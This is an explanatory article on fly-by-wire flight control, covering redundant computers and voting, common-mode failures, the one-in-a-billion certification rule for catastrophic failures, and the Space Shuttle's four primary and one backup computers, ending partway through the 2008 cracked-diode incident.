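# Fly-by-wire flight control: redundant computers, voting and the accepted risk of failure

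## How fly-by-wire works and why computers are duplicated

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's inputs into electrical commands to the control surfaces, the hinged panels on the wings and tail that steer the aircraft. Older designs use a mechanical connection. In a light aeroplane, steel cables run from the control stick over pulleys to the surfaces, and the pilot's arm supplies the force. In large or fast aircraft, the air pushes back too hard for the pilot to move the surfaces by hand, so the cables move valves instead, and pressurised hydraulic fluid moves the surfaces. Fly-by-wire aircraft generally keep the hydraulics but replace the mechanical link between the pilot and the valves with electrical signals.

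Airbus first flew a digital fly-by-wire airliner, the A320, in 1987, and Boeing followed with the 777 in 1994. Both manufacturers now use the technology in their new aircraft, according to NASA, which did much of the early research.

Mechanical controls tend to fail gradually, but if all the flight control computers stop and the aircraft has no other link to its control surfaces, the crew loses control immediately. Airliners therefore carry several computers, and much of the engineering concerns how to compare their results, how to exclude a faulty one, and what might stop them all at once.

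### One pull on the stick

On 25 May 1972, NASA test pilot Gary Krier took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California in a converted F-8 Crusader, a naval fighter. *Computers Take Flight* (Tomayko, 2000) describes it as the first digital fly-by-wire aircraft to operate without a mechanical backup. Engineers had removed the mechanical controls and installed a guidance computer of the type used on the Apollo lunar lander. A simpler analog system, which worked with continuously varying voltages instead of numbers, was available in case the digital one failed. Analog fly-by-wire already existed, but with a digital computer, engineers could change the control law (the rule that turns pilot inputs and sensor data into surface movements) in software instead of redesigning circuits.

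When Krier pulled the stick back to raise the nose, transformers produced a voltage that depended on how far the stick had moved. Its full rearward travel of 5.9 inches gave three volts. A converter turned the voltage into a digital number. The computer applied the control law to that number, and another converter turned the result back into a voltage for the actuator, which moves the control surface. In current designs, a sensor also measures the surface's position, and the actuator keeps moving until that position matches the command.

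Even a control law that only imitated cables needed a dead zone, a small range of stick movement that has no effect. Cables develop one as they stretch with age. Without one in the software, the control surface would have followed every tiny motion of the pilot's hand, and the pilot's corrections could have built up into an oscillation. The engineers found the right width for each axis by trial and error.

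In 1976 NASA replaced the single Apollo computer with three IBM machines, which repeated a full control cycle every 20 milliseconds. The computers spent the first two milliseconds of each cycle synchronising and reading inputs, and the next three choosing among redundant sensor readings. The first control law calculation took another two milliseconds, and then the computers sent commands to the actuators. They had about six milliseconds at the end of the cycle for self-tests.

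In the F-8's simplest mode, the surfaces only followed the stick. In other modes, the computers also read gyroscopes and moved the surfaces to damp motion the pilot had not commanded. In many later designs, the computers treat the stick position as a command for a result, such as a certain rate of roll, and work out which surfaces to move and how far. This makes the sensors as critical as the stick. An important measurement is the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. On many airliners, an air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU) sends this angle to the computers, along with speed, altitude, attitude and acceleration.

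Removing the rods, cables and pulleys saved weight and space and left fewer parts to wear. More importantly for designers, the aircraft no longer has to be stable by itself. In a conventional layout, the centre of gravity is ahead of the point where the wing's lift acts, so the nose tends to drop and the tail has to push downward to hold it up. With the centre of gravity behind that point, the tail can push upward and help support the aircraft, so both tail and wing can be smaller. Tomayko cites a Boeing study of the KC-135 tanker, which estimated that relaxing its stability would cut the airframe's weight by 25% with no loss of payload.

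An unstable aircraft needs constant correction. An unstable fighter's motion can start to diverge after 40 to 100 milliseconds without a correct command, according to Lala and Harper's *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications*, a 1994 survey from the laboratory that wrote the F-8's software. Airliners keep far more of their natural stability than fighters do, but their computers still have to work all the time. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, applies the same flight control rule to manual, powered and fly-by-wire systems.

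### Losing a command and carrying out a wrong one

A flight control computer can fail by stopping, so that no command reaches the control surface, or by continuing to run and issuing a wrong command. In a bad case, the wrong command drives the surface to the end of its travel and holds it there, which engineers call a hardover.

Spare computers protect against the loss of commands, since each one makes it less likely that none is working, but they increase the risk of wrong commands. If either of two computers can move a surface, that risk is roughly double what it would be with one. A wrong command is also harder to detect than a missing one, because a faulty computer may send a well-formed signal for ten degrees of elevator when the correct value is two. To catch the error, the system needs a value from another source to compare it with, before the aircraft has moved far off its path. However,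 any monitor that can switch off a faulty computer can also switch off a healthy one by mistake.

A computer can make errors even when its hardware is not broken. In a single event upset, an energetic particle strikes a chip and changes one stored bit. The circuit may work normally afterwards, but the computer calculates with a wrong number until something overwrites the bit.

Two terms from automatic landing describe how much protection a design gives. A fail-passive system disconnects after a failure without pushing the aircraft significantly off its path or out of trim, and the pilot takes over. A fail-operational system completes the landing automatically. It can usually do this after only one failure, and a second would leave it only passive. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for All-Weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022), the European regulator's landing standards, still treat the two kinds of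 system separately.

Two computers that check each other are enough for a fail-passive system. When their outputs disagree, there is no way to determine which is wrong, but both can disconnect. Fail-operational systems need more computers. Lala and Harper describe the ones that wide-bodied jets of the early 1970s used to land in fog. The Boeing 747 had three analog computers. The Lockheed L-1011 had two pairs of digital ones, so that one pair could disconnect and leave the other in control. These systems had to be almost perfect for only about 15 seconds. The pilot would abandon the automatic landing at 100 feet if the system could no longer survive a failure, and below that height the landing went ahead.

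Whether a fail-passive system is good enough depends on what can take over when it fails. Engine controllers commonly have just two computers because the crew can shut down an engine and fly on with the others. If a full-time fly-by-wire system has no mechanical backup, nothing can take over from it, so it has to be fail-operational from take-off to landing.

### Channels and voting

Fly-by-wire systems are usually built from channels. Each channel is a complete, separate computing path that can produce a control command, with its own processor, memory and connections to the sensors and actuators. With three channels, a voter (the logic or mechanism that chooses one value from several) can reject the output of a single faulty one. John von Neumann worked out the principle for unreliable computer parts in lectures in 1952, long before digital computers were small enough to carry on aircraft.

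Lala and Harper describe voting at several points along the path. At the input, the computers compare redundant sensors. Healthy sensors never agree exactly, so a common method is mid-value selection, which takes the middle of three readings. Suppose three sensors report angles of attack of 4.1, 4.2 and 19 degrees. Mid-value selection gives 4.2, whereas the faulty third reading would pull the average up to 9.1. The F-8 took the middle value when it had three good signals and the average when it had two. When only one was left, it used that signal without being able to check it against another.

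The channels then compare their results. If they start in the same state, receive identical inputs and run the same program, their outputs should match bit for bit, and any difference means a fault. The F-8 worked this way. Some other systems relax these conditions and accept outputs that agree within a threshold. Lala and Harper criticised this approach because a tight threshold causes false alarms, a wide one lets real faults through, and the right width changes with the manoeuvre. When a channel loses the vote, the others block its output through a hardware interlock that only a majority of channels can operate.

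The last vote can be mechanical, because the failure of a single electronic voter could defeat the whole system. A typical actuator therefore has several electrical or hydraulic inputs, and the healthy majority can hold it in the right position even when one input goes hardover.

On 17 September 1976, on the F-8's second flight with three computers, channel A failed just after Krier had levelled off from a supersonic climb at about 40,000 feet. The computer tried to restart and then quit, and Krier landed on the other two. On 28 January 1977 the same channel failed again in almost the same conditions. The computer detected a memory error and tried to restart 19 times before declaring itself failed. Tomayko reports that in both cases the system identified the failure in under 300 milliseconds, the control surfaces did not move unexpectedly, and the pilot noticed no change in how the aircraft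 flew. The project completed 211 flights over 13 years, according to NASA's *45th Anniversary of the Digital Fly-by-Wire First Flight*, and the three-computer system never failed completely in operation.

That is good evidence that voting works against single failures, but 211 flights are too few to reveal very rare failures, such as one that happens once in a million.

### What the arithmetic promises, and where it breaks

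For very rare events engineers have to calculate. Suppose that a channel fails with probability p = 10^-4, or one in ten thousand, during a one-hour flight, and that channels fail independently. A two-out-of-three vote fails when at least two channels fail. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10^-8,

or about one flight in 33 million. One channel alone would fail more than 3,000 times as often.

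Now add a fourth channel, and suppose that the system removes each faulty channel before the next one fails. It can then survive two failures, and only the loss of at least three channels defeats it:

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ ≈ 4 × 10^-12.

This result depends on removing failed channels. If the system always required three of the four channels to agree, two failures would be enough to defeat it. Four channels form six possible pairs, so the probability would be about 6 × 10^-8, twice as high as with three channels.

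An airliner's fly-by-wire system must have a failure probability of no more than about 10^-9 per flight hour. On these figures, four channels easily meet that requirement, but three do not.

Both results come from multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the failure of one channel makes the failure of another no more likely. Designers therefore try to keep failures independent. Lala and Harper ask for separate power supplies and clocks in each channel, and for electrical isolation that can withstand a short circuit to the highest voltage in the neighbouring channel. These measures protect against a burnt-out component but not against a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables or corrupts several redundant parts at once.

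If 1% of channel failures are of this kind and occur in every channel at once, the probability of such a failure is 0.01 × 10^-4 = 10^-6 per flight, however many channels there are.

| Arrangement | Independent failures only | With 1% common to all channels |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 10^-4 | 10^-4 |
| Two-out-of-three vote | 3 × 10^-8 | about 1.03 × 10^-6 |
| Four channels, lost when three fail | 4 × 10^-12 | about 1.00 × 10^-6 |

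The common cause now accounts for nearly all of the risk, so the fourth computer, which had seemed to cut the total risk by a factor of several thousand, lowers it by only about 3%. Reaching 10^-9 with these channels would require that no more than one channel failure in 100,000 be common to all of them. Lala and Harper reach the same ratio by a slightly different route, reasoning that a designer would have to convince a sceptical certifier that fewer than one fault in 100,000 could defeat the planned protections.

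The 1% is only an illustration, but shared causes of failure are easy to find. Lightning, strong radio signals and heat can reach all of an aircraft's channels, and a manufacturing defect can affect a whole batch of computers. IBM had predicted that the F-8's computers would run for 5,494 hours between failures, but by mid-1975 the first seven were averaging 204 hours. Engineers traced many of the faults to the circuit boards, whose makers had thinned the coating fluid so much that it seeped between the layers and expanded when the computer warmed up. The defect never disabled all three channels in one flight, but the three computers, which were meant to be independent safeguards, had the same weakness and warmed up at the same time.

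Software is a worse problem because the copies are exact. When three channels run the same program on the same inputs, bit-for-bit comparison is good at exposing a hardware fault. But a programming error will produce the same wrong output in all three channels in the same cycle, so the vote will not detect it.

By 1994 Lala and Harper regarded random hardware faults as a solved problem and common-mode failures as the main remaining cause of failure in well-designed systems. They had no comparable theory for common-mode failures. Instead, they suggested avoiding such faults in design, removing them in testing, and tolerating the rest in flight. If each of these layers caught 99% of the faults that reached it, only one in a million would get through. They admitted that this analysis was not rigorous. It assumes that the layers are independent, but an error subtle enough to escape the designers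 may well escape the testers too.

Identical computers protect against faults that occur one at a time, but adding more of them does almost nothing about a fault they all share. To protect against shared faults, the computers have to differ in some way, so several fly-by-wire designs use different processors or separately written software.

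## The one-in-a-billion rule for catastrophic failures

In the United States, section 25.1309 of the airworthiness standards for large aircraft covers almost every system on an airliner. It requires every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the entire operating life of all aircraft of one type. EASA has a matching rule under the same number. The limit of about 10^-9 per flight hour comes from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), not from the rule itself. That document describes one acceptable way of complying, and manufacturers may propose others.

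A failure condition is the effect on the aircraft of one or more failures, such as the loss of all pitch control. The more severe the effect, the lower its probability has to be:

| Severity | Typical effect | Term in the rule | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | about 10^-3 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work, possibly injuries | Remote | about 10^-5 or less |
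| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a small number of serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | about 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | about 10^-9 or less |

The limits are approximate. For the two most severe classes, the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit, because the failure rates used in the calculation are uncertain.

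Moving a failure condition from hazardous to catastrophic makes the limit 100 times stricter, but the boundary between the two categories is not sharp. When the FAA last revised the rule, Canada's regulator argued that any death should count as catastrophic. The FAA had suggested that a "small number" of deaths should mean one. It rejected the Canadian proposal and dropped its own after manufacturers objected, according to its *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Manufacturers have drawn the line differently depending on the size of the aircraft and the fleet, and they may continue to do so.

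A separate requirement forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), an earlier version of the guidance, already told engineers to assume that any single part could fail on any flight. Even a calculated failure rate of 10^-12 per hour does not exempt a design from this requirement. Engineers may disregard a failure only if any experienced person would agree that it would not occur, and they may not use probabilities to argue this. Other rules cover a few special cases, such as jammed control surfaces and disintegrating engine rotors.

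The ban on catastrophic single failures also covers any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. A common-mode failure that could stop all four channels of a system would violate the ban even if the manufacturer calculated its probability at 10^-10 per hour, a tenth of the numerical limit.

### Per flight hour and per failure condition

The limit applies to an average over a whole fleet. In principle, engineers predict how many times a failure condition will occur over the lives of all aircraft of the type, and divide by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In practice, they usually calculate the probability for one flight of average length and divide by its length in hours. If the average flight lasts four hours and the probability of losing pitch control during it is 4 × 10^-9, the result is 10^-9 per flight hour.

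This method gives misleading results for a failure that matters only in one phase of flight. A fault in the landing system of a long-haul aircraft might be dangerous for only a minute or two, and dividing its probability by ten hours of flying would make it look ten times less likely. For such cases the FAA tells engineers to calculate the probability per flight and divide by one hour, however long the flight is.

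The limit of 10^-9 applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition. Loss of pitch control is one such condition, and the probabilities of all the ways it can happen must together stay within the limit. The accepted probability of a crash therefore depends on how many catastrophic failure conditions the aircraft has, since 10^-9 is the limit for only one of them.

### Where the number came from

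British regulators were already setting targets of this kind for automatic landing in the 1960s. Airlines wanted to land in fog too thick for the pilot to see the runway, and the Air Registration Board, then the country's airworthiness authority, had to decide how reliable the equipment should be. Pilots landing by hand had roughly one fatal accident in a million landings, so the board set a limit of one in ten million for the automatic system. The comparison was fairly simple because the system took over a single task from the pilot, and the accident record for that task already existed.

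For Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing at the time, the regulators needed a target for all the aircraft's systems. The FAA gives their reasoning in its guidance:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, a rate of 10^-6 per hour.
2. By a rough estimate, 10% of them resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems. That gave 10^-7 per hour as the limit for all systems together.
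3. Proving that every hazard on the aircraft added up to less than 10^-7 turned out to be onerous and somewhat impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10^-9 per hour.

The Concorde standard stopped at the second step. The British authority added the limit for individual failure conditions when it incorporated the Concorde requirements into its general rules.

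In the United States, the verbal standard is much older than the number. American regulations used "extremely remote", the predecessor of today's "extremely improbable", as early as 1945, and in 1970 the FAA put probability terms into the general rule for aircraft systems. It assigned the British numerical values to those terms in *System Design Analysis* (1982), the first version of the guidance, and the values have not changed since.

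The one-in-a-billion figure came from the accident record and engineering judgement. The accident rate was observed, though regulators rounded it to a power of ten. The 10% was an estimate, and the 100 was an assumption. Nothing in the FAA's account suggests that anyone asked passengers what risk they would accept.

The Concorde target was also less ambitious than the one for automatic landing. If systems already caused a tenth of severe accidents, then 10^-7 per hour was the existing rate of such system-caused accidents, and new aircraft only had to be no worse. The FAA describes a similar aim. Aircraft were acquiring more systems whose failure could be fatal, and the agency wanted to prevent this from raising the accident rate. It has kept the values because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable.

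### What the limit would allow today

The world's airlines now make roughly 40 million flights a year. If these average two hours, the total is 80 million flight hours. At 10^-7 per hour, system failures could cause

80,000,000 × 10^-7 = 8

catastrophic accidents a year. That is about as many fatal accidents as airlines now have from all causes in a bad year. A single failure condition at the limit of 10^-9, if every aircraft in the world had it, would cause an accident about once in 12 years.

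Traffic has grown enormously since the 1960s, and accidents from other causes have become much rarer, so an allowance that only preserved that decade's level of safety would look very generous today. However, 10^-9 is the maximum probability allowed for each failure condition, and many conditions fall far below it. The FAA states that these values are not its goals or expectations for accident rates.

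For a very successful aircraft type, the number also fits badly with the term "extremely improbable". If a manufacturer builds 5,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 300 million hours in total. A failure condition with a probability of exactly 10^-9 per hour would then have about a 26% chance of occurring at least once, which is a weak basis for saying that nobody expects it to happen. With 100 such conditions, the expected number of accidents would be 30. Partly for this reason, the FAA does not accept a calculation alone. If experience shows that a failure condition can occur, a calculated probability below 10^-9 per hour does not make it extremely improbable.

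The assumption of 100 catastrophic failure conditions is the weakest step in the derivation. It was a convenient round number from the era of Concorde, and later aircraft have more functions that depend on computers, with more connections between them. The rule limits the probability of each condition but not their total. An aircraft with 300 conditions, each at the limit, would meet the numerical test even though their combined probability would be three times what the British regulators had intended.

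Military requirements have been looser. The US Air Force's 1975 flight control specification, MIL-F-9490D, allowed flight control failures to cause five aircraft losses per ten million flight hours in large transports and one per 100,000 hours in fighters, unless the buyer had set another figure. These limits covered the flight control system as a whole. The fighter limit was 100 times the British allowance for all of an airliner's systems combined, but fighters carry only one or two people, who have ejection seats.

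### How engineers calculate the probability

A safety assessment starts with a list of the aircraft's functions. For each one, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped or went wrong, and assign the result to a severity class. They do this early because the severity determines how much redundancy the design needs. A catastrophic failure condition usually requires a detailed analysis, commonly done with a fault tree.

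A fault tree has the failure condition at the top, and engineers trace its possible causes down to individual parts whose failure rates they know or can estimate. If any one of several causes would be enough, they join the causes with an OR gate and add the probabilities, which is accurate when the probabilities are small. If several things must all go wrong, they use an AND gate and multiply the probabilities.

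Suppose an aircraft loses pitch control if all three of its flight control channels fail, or if both of its hydraulic supplies fail. The top of the tree is an OR gate with two branches, and under each branch is an AND gate. If each channel has a probability of 10^-4 of failing in an hour and each hydraulic supply 10^-5, the total is

(10^-4)³ + (10^-5)² = 10^-12 + 10^-10 ≈ 10^-10.

Minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the condition. This tree has two, one with three failures and one with two. A cut set with only one failure would mean that a single failure could cause a catastrophe, and the designers would have to change the system however improbable that failure was.

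Like the arithmetic of voting, this multiplication is valid only if failures are independent, and the FAA warns that such independence "may not exist in the practical sense". It describes three analyses for finding hidden connections. A zonal analysis examines equipment in the same part of the aircraft, where a leak or a badly routed cable could affect several systems. A particular risk analysis considers outside events such as fire, lightning, a bird strike or a burst tyre. A common mode analysis looks for shared errors in specification, design, manufacture and maintenance. The guidance also lists a failed sensor that supplies data to several systems as a possible common cause.

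These studies depend on engineers thinking of the right connection between failures. If they find one and cannot remove it, the rule treats the connected failures as a single failure. The fault tree still produces a very small probability when they miss a connection, with no sign of the error.

Errors in the failure rates also multiply. Underestimating the rate by a factor of about 27, as IBM did for the F-8 computers, would make the loss of three independent channels almost 20,000 times as likely as calculated. Engineers are supposed to use a part's mature failure rate, after early defects have disappeared and before it wears out, but they may have little experience with a new design. Where they cannot check an important assumption, the FAA asks them to build extra caution into the analysis or the design.

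Some calculations also include the probability of an outside condition, and accepted values for that probability can differ widely. For the probability that a flight will need a stall warning, the FAA lists both 10^-2, based on observations in service, and 4 × 10^-6, from a Dutch study that it sponsored. If a stall warning system's failure is catastrophic only on flights that need the warning, the system's allowed failure probability is 2,500 times lower with the first value than with the second.

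The calculation leaves out almost all human error, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on mistakes by pilots or mechanics. If specialists judge that pilots will recognise a failure and that the necessary response will not overload them, the analysis can assume that they will respond correctly. A failure probability expressed in billionths can therefore depend on the assumption that pilots make no mistakes.

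The 10^-9 limit also does not cover design errors. The FAA applies its numerical limits to "statistically controllable" hazards, and a wrong requirement or a programming mistake does not occur at random with a known rate per hour, as a component failure does. For complex systems, the guidance instead relies on development assurance, a planned process of reviews, checks and tests that becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences become more severe. Whether any such process can show that software meets the 10^-9 limit is disputed.

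### Hidden failures

A latent failure is one that nobody detects when it occurs. For example, a backup valve might stick while the main valve is still working. The aircraft flies normally and the crew sees no warning, but the aircraft no longer has a working backup. The fault may go unnoticed for months, until a mechanic tests the backup valve or the main valve fails too.

Engineers can include this in a fault tree. If a part has a failure rate of 4 × 10^-6 per hour and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours, the probability that it has failed by the end of that interval is about

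4 × 10^-6 × 1,000 = 4 × 10^-3.

They then multiply this by the probability that the other part fails during a flight. More frequent tests reduce the result without making the tested part more reliable.

Risk can differ greatly between flights even when the average is within the limit. Suppose a backup has failed unnoticed on one flight in 1,000, and the main system fails at a rate of 10^-6 per hour. The average probability of losing both is 10^-9 per hour, so the design meets the limit. But all of this risk falls on the one flight with the failed backup, where it is 10^-6 per hour, or 1,000 times the permitted average. One more failure on that flight would be catastrophic, and neither the passengers nor the crew know it.

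Until 2024 the American rule allowed the FAA to certify such a design. The agency acknowledged this gap when it revised the rule, and said that inadequate standards for latent failures had contributed to accidents and incidents. Under the new text, manufacturers must, as far as practical, eliminate significant latent failures, meaning those that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Where they cannot, they must minimize how long the failure stays hidden. In the guidance, monitors that detect the failure immediately are the first choice, followed in order of preference by automatic self-tests or pilot checks, with scheduled maintenance as a last resort.

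Stricter conditions apply when only two failures are enough for a catastrophe and one of them could remain hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that:

- adding further fault tolerance, such as a monitor or another backup, is impractical
- once the hidden failure has occurred, the remaining probability of a catastrophe is no more than about 10^-5 per flight hour
- for each active failure, the probabilities of all the hidden failures that could combine with it add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

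These conditions apply in addition to the 10^-9 limit. The design in the stuck-backup example would barely pass, provided its makers could show that a better one was impractical.

The FAA's guidance includes a worked example of a catastrophic failure condition with seven minimal cut sets, on an aircraft whose average flight lasts 2.5 hours. The probabilities of the seven cut sets add up to about 2.2 × 10^-9 per flight, or 9 × 10^-10 per hour. This total meets the overall limit, but three of the cut sets fail the new requirements.

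One of these cut sets contains the part that fails at a rate of 4 × 10^-6 per hour and is tested every 1,000 hours. The probability that it has failed unnoticed is four times the limit of 1 in 1,000. Testing it every 250 hours would solve the problem. The other two cut sets share a different hidden failure, whose probability is only 1 in 100,000 because it is tested for every ten hours. But once it has occurred, either of two active failures would cause a catastrophe, and their combined rate is 3 × 10^-5 per hour. More frequent tests would not help, since the limit on this remaining risk assumes that the hidden failure has already occurred. The designers would have to make the active parts more reliable or add another layer of protection.

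### The 2024 revision and later changes

The revision took a long time. In 1999, American accident investigators asked for more reliable rudder systems and for aircraft that could survive a jammed control. An advisory group proposed common criteria for hidden failures in May 2010, and EASA adopted them in January 2020. The FAA's version took effect on 26 September 2024.

Most of the arguments were about matching EASA's text, because a manufacturer that sells aircraft in both the United States and Europe has to satisfy both authorities. The FAA had proposed a limit of 1 in 1,000 for every significant latent failure that designers could not practically eliminate. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, objected that the limit would apply even if four or five other failures also had to occur before anything serious happened. The FAA moved the general limit into the guidance, as one possible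 way to comply, and kept it in the rule only for catastrophes caused by two failures. It also agreed to exempt a latent failure if the system would meet the normal limits even assuming the failure had already occurred.

The FAA also added the "hazardous" class, which European rules already had, and made essential maintenance checks a formal condition of the aircraft's approval. A companion rule for flight controls now requires a warning when the system enters a mode that significantly changes how the aircraft handles, and an indication when a control is near the limit of its authority. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot may not be able to feel either condition through the stick.

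The new requirements apply to new designs submitted for approval. The authorities decide case by case whether they also apply to changes to an existing type, so airliners certified decades ago can remain in production and service under older versions of the rule.

The American rule had not changed again by June 2026, according to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. In Europe, the newest amendment listed in EASA's *CS-25 Large Aeroplanes* as of August 2026 dated from December 2023. That amendment, made by EASA's *ED Decision 2023/021/R* (2023), updated the guidance on development assurance, the process meant to catch the design errors that the 10^-9 calculation leaves out.

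## The Space Shuttle: four identical computers and a different fifth

The Space Shuttle first flew into orbit on 12 April 1981. Its airframe was unstable during ascent and re-entry, so nobody could fly it without constant corrections from its computers. Earlier American spacecraft had come down in the sea under parachutes, and a crude backup was enough to get the crew home. The Shuttle had to glide to a runway without engine power, which demanded as much of the control system as any other part of the mission. *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements*, a NASA history of the design, says a backup with reduced performance was therefore not feasible.

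NASA required the Shuttle to continue its mission after any single failure and to return safely after any two. Its engineers preferred to find failures by comparing units doing the same job rather than by relying on built-in test circuits, which had failed on earlier spacecraft and given misleading results. They needed four units so that three would remain for a majority vote after the first failure.

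The original, stricter plan required normal operation even after two failures, which took five computers. NASA relaxed this requirement to save money, but had already bought the fifth computer and designed it into the system. *Computers in Spaceflight* (Tomayko, 1988) cites the reliability projections behind the decision to use four. In those projections, computer failures would crash a fly-by-wire aircraft with three computers three times in a million flights, and one with four computers four times in a billion. The voting formulas 3p² and 4p³ give exactly these figures if each computer fails once in 1,000 flights.

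### Keeping four computers in step

During ascent and landing, four IBM computers ran the same program. Each controlled its own group of data buses (the shared wires that connect computers to sensors and actuators) but listened to all the groups. When one computer requested a sensor reading, all four received the reply. They therefore worked from the same inputs and, like the F-8's computers, were supposed to produce identical outputs.

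The designers first hoped to let the computers run separately and compare answers occasionally, but small differences between their clocks soon put them out of step. In the final design, each computer sent the others a three-bit code whenever it accepted an input, delivered an output or switched to a new process. It then waited up to four milliseconds for their codes and ignored any computer whose code was wrong or late. The computers also exchanged a summary of their latest commands about six times a second, and three mismatches in a row counted as a failure. All this took only 5% or 6% of each computer's processing capacity.

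*Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (Sklaroff, 1976) described how the crew would learn of a computer failure. A computer's warning light came on when at least two others had voted against it, so a single faulty computer could not turn on a healthy one's light. The astronauts then decided whether to switch the computer off. NASA did not want computers switched off automatically, because one software error might then have shut down all four.

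### Overpowering a wrong command at the actuator

At some points in the flight, a control surface driven to the end of its travel could have destroyed the Shuttle within 10 to 400 milliseconds. The crew could not react that fast, so the actuator had to resist a wrong command before anyone had identified the faulty computer.

Each computer sent its command to a separate hydraulic port on the actuator, and a heavy steel bar combined the ports' forces. If one computer commanded full deflection while the other three commanded two degrees, the three ports overpowered the fourth. IBM's engineers called this a force fight. It used up some of the actuator's strength, so if the pressure difference stayed large for long enough, the actuator bypassed the outvoted port and the others regained their full force. If only two ports were left and their commands conflicted, neither could overpower the other,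 and they would push against each other until the crew reset one of them.

This method works only if the healthy computers send almost identical commands. *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System*, Spector and Gifford's 1984 interview with the IBM team, describes alternatives the team rejected. One was to run several independent systems, each with its own sensors. Near touchdown, one system might calculate that the Shuttle was a few feet too high and command the nose down, while another calculated that it was a few feet too low and commanded the nose up. The two commands would cancel out. The team also considered putting one computer in charge with the others on standby, but a replacement would have had only about 0.4 seconds to take over, and a faulty standby computer might have taken control by mistake.

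An early failure tested the chosen design in 1977, when a cracked solder joint in one computer began opening and closing as a Boeing 747 released the test orbiter *Enterprise* for its first free glide. The computer mixed a dozen errors with good data for about 0.4 seconds before the others excluded it. The crew switched it off and landed normally.

### The backup and its separate software

Garman (1981) writes in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* that NASA could not accept that one software error might stop four healthy computers in mid-flight, so in 1976 it decided to load different software into the fifth. Garman was deputy chief of the NASA division responsible for the Shuttle's software.

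IBM wrote the primary software in Houston, and Rockwell wrote the backup in California with a different operating system. But both teams worked from the same requirements, used the same programming language and compiler, and wrote for the same model of computer. IBM's programmers remembered about half a dozen compiler faults from the early test programme, though none that they considered catastrophic.

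In flight, the backup read the sensor data that the primary computers requested and calculated its own commands, which had no effect until an astronaut pressed a button on the hand controller. The crew could not switch back afterwards. If the primary computers stopped, the astronauts had about ten seconds to react. If they failed while commanding the engines to swing hard over at the moment of greatest air pressure, the crew had 0.4 seconds, hardly enough time to notice the problem and press the button. No crew had used the backup on a mission by the time of the 1984 interview.

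Garman doubted that the backup made the Shuttle safer. He told Tomayko that it had probably done "more damage to the system as a whole", partly because it took pressure off the developers of the primary software. The two operating systems were also hard to synchronize. The backup gave each task a fixed slot in a repeating cycle, whereas the primary software let urgent tasks interrupt others. The backup could follow the primary computers only if they requested data at precisely predictable times, so late in development IBM had to make their timing more regular.

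### The timing error of April 1981

On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the Shuttle's first planned launch, astronauts and technicians could not start the backup software. The error was in the primary software and had occurred when technicians switched on the first computer. The backup had seemed to be at fault because the primary computers had been running perfectly for about 30 hours.

When that computer started, it calculated a start time for its repeating tasks so that they would run in step with the data the Shuttle transmitted to the ground. If the start time had already passed, the operating system delayed the start by as many whole cycles as needed.

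This calculation required the current time. Four computers reading their own clocks would have obtained slightly different values, so the software normally used the time of the first entry in its queue of scheduled tasks. That entry was identical in all four computers and only slightly ahead of the real time. The queue was supposed to be empty when the first computer started, so that computer could use its clock.

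In 1978 programmers added a short delay to a routine that prepared the data buses. The delay placed an entry in the queue just before the computer calculated the start time. Because the queue was no longer empty, the computer used this entry as the current time. The entry was ahead of the actual time, but at first the difference was too small to matter. In 1979 programmers lengthened the delay from 50 to 80 milliseconds to solve an unrelated overload problem. The entry was now far enough ahead that the computer could mistake a start time in the near future for one in the past. This could happen during 15 milliseconds of every second, so the chance was 1 in 67 each time technicians started the first computer.

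During the countdown, the operating system postponed the start by one cycle of 40 milliseconds, and almost every task in all four computers then ran one cycle late. One of the few exceptions was the task that read two units receiving commands from Mission Control. IBM had not converted this task to the more regular timing, so it ran at the correct moment, one cycle earlier than the backup expected. To protect itself from a failing primary system, the backup ignored any bus with unexpected traffic. It therefore ignored two of the four groups of buses and could not synchronise.

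Technicians cleared the problem by turning the computers off and on again. NASA launched two days later with the error still in the program, because the engineers knew by then that it could arise only at start-up. IBM found the full explanation about eight hours after launch. Engineers later spent eight hours switching computers on and off in a laboratory and reproduced the failure on the 75th attempt. Garman writes that the same problem had apparently occurred in a laboratory four months before the flight, but nobody had traced it to the error.

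All four primary computers were late by the same amount, so voting could not reveal the mistake. The backup did, but Garman considered the error harmless in itself. The error stopped the launch only because the backup depended on the primary computers' exact timing.

### The cracked diode of May 2008

On 13 May 2008, a Shuttle was taking on propellant for mission STS-124 when computer 4 began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later, computer 2 disagreed with all the others. While engineers were troubleshooting, the last two computers began to disagree with each other as well. None of the four was faulty, according to NASA's *Test Stories* and *Murphy Was an Optimist*, a talk on unusual failures by Honeywell engineer Kevin Driscoll.

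The fault was in a unit that passed data to the computers. A diode, which lets current flow in only one direction, had cracked right through. The gap turned it into a capacitor, which stores charge, and some of the pulses in the unit's messages became too weak.

A digital receiver reads a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0. It may read a voltage in between as either, depending on the individual receiver, its temperature and its power supply. Computer 4 apparently had the least sensitive receiver and was the first to miss some of the weakened pulses. As the crack widened, computer 2 missed them too. All the computers were working properly, but they no longer received the same messages.

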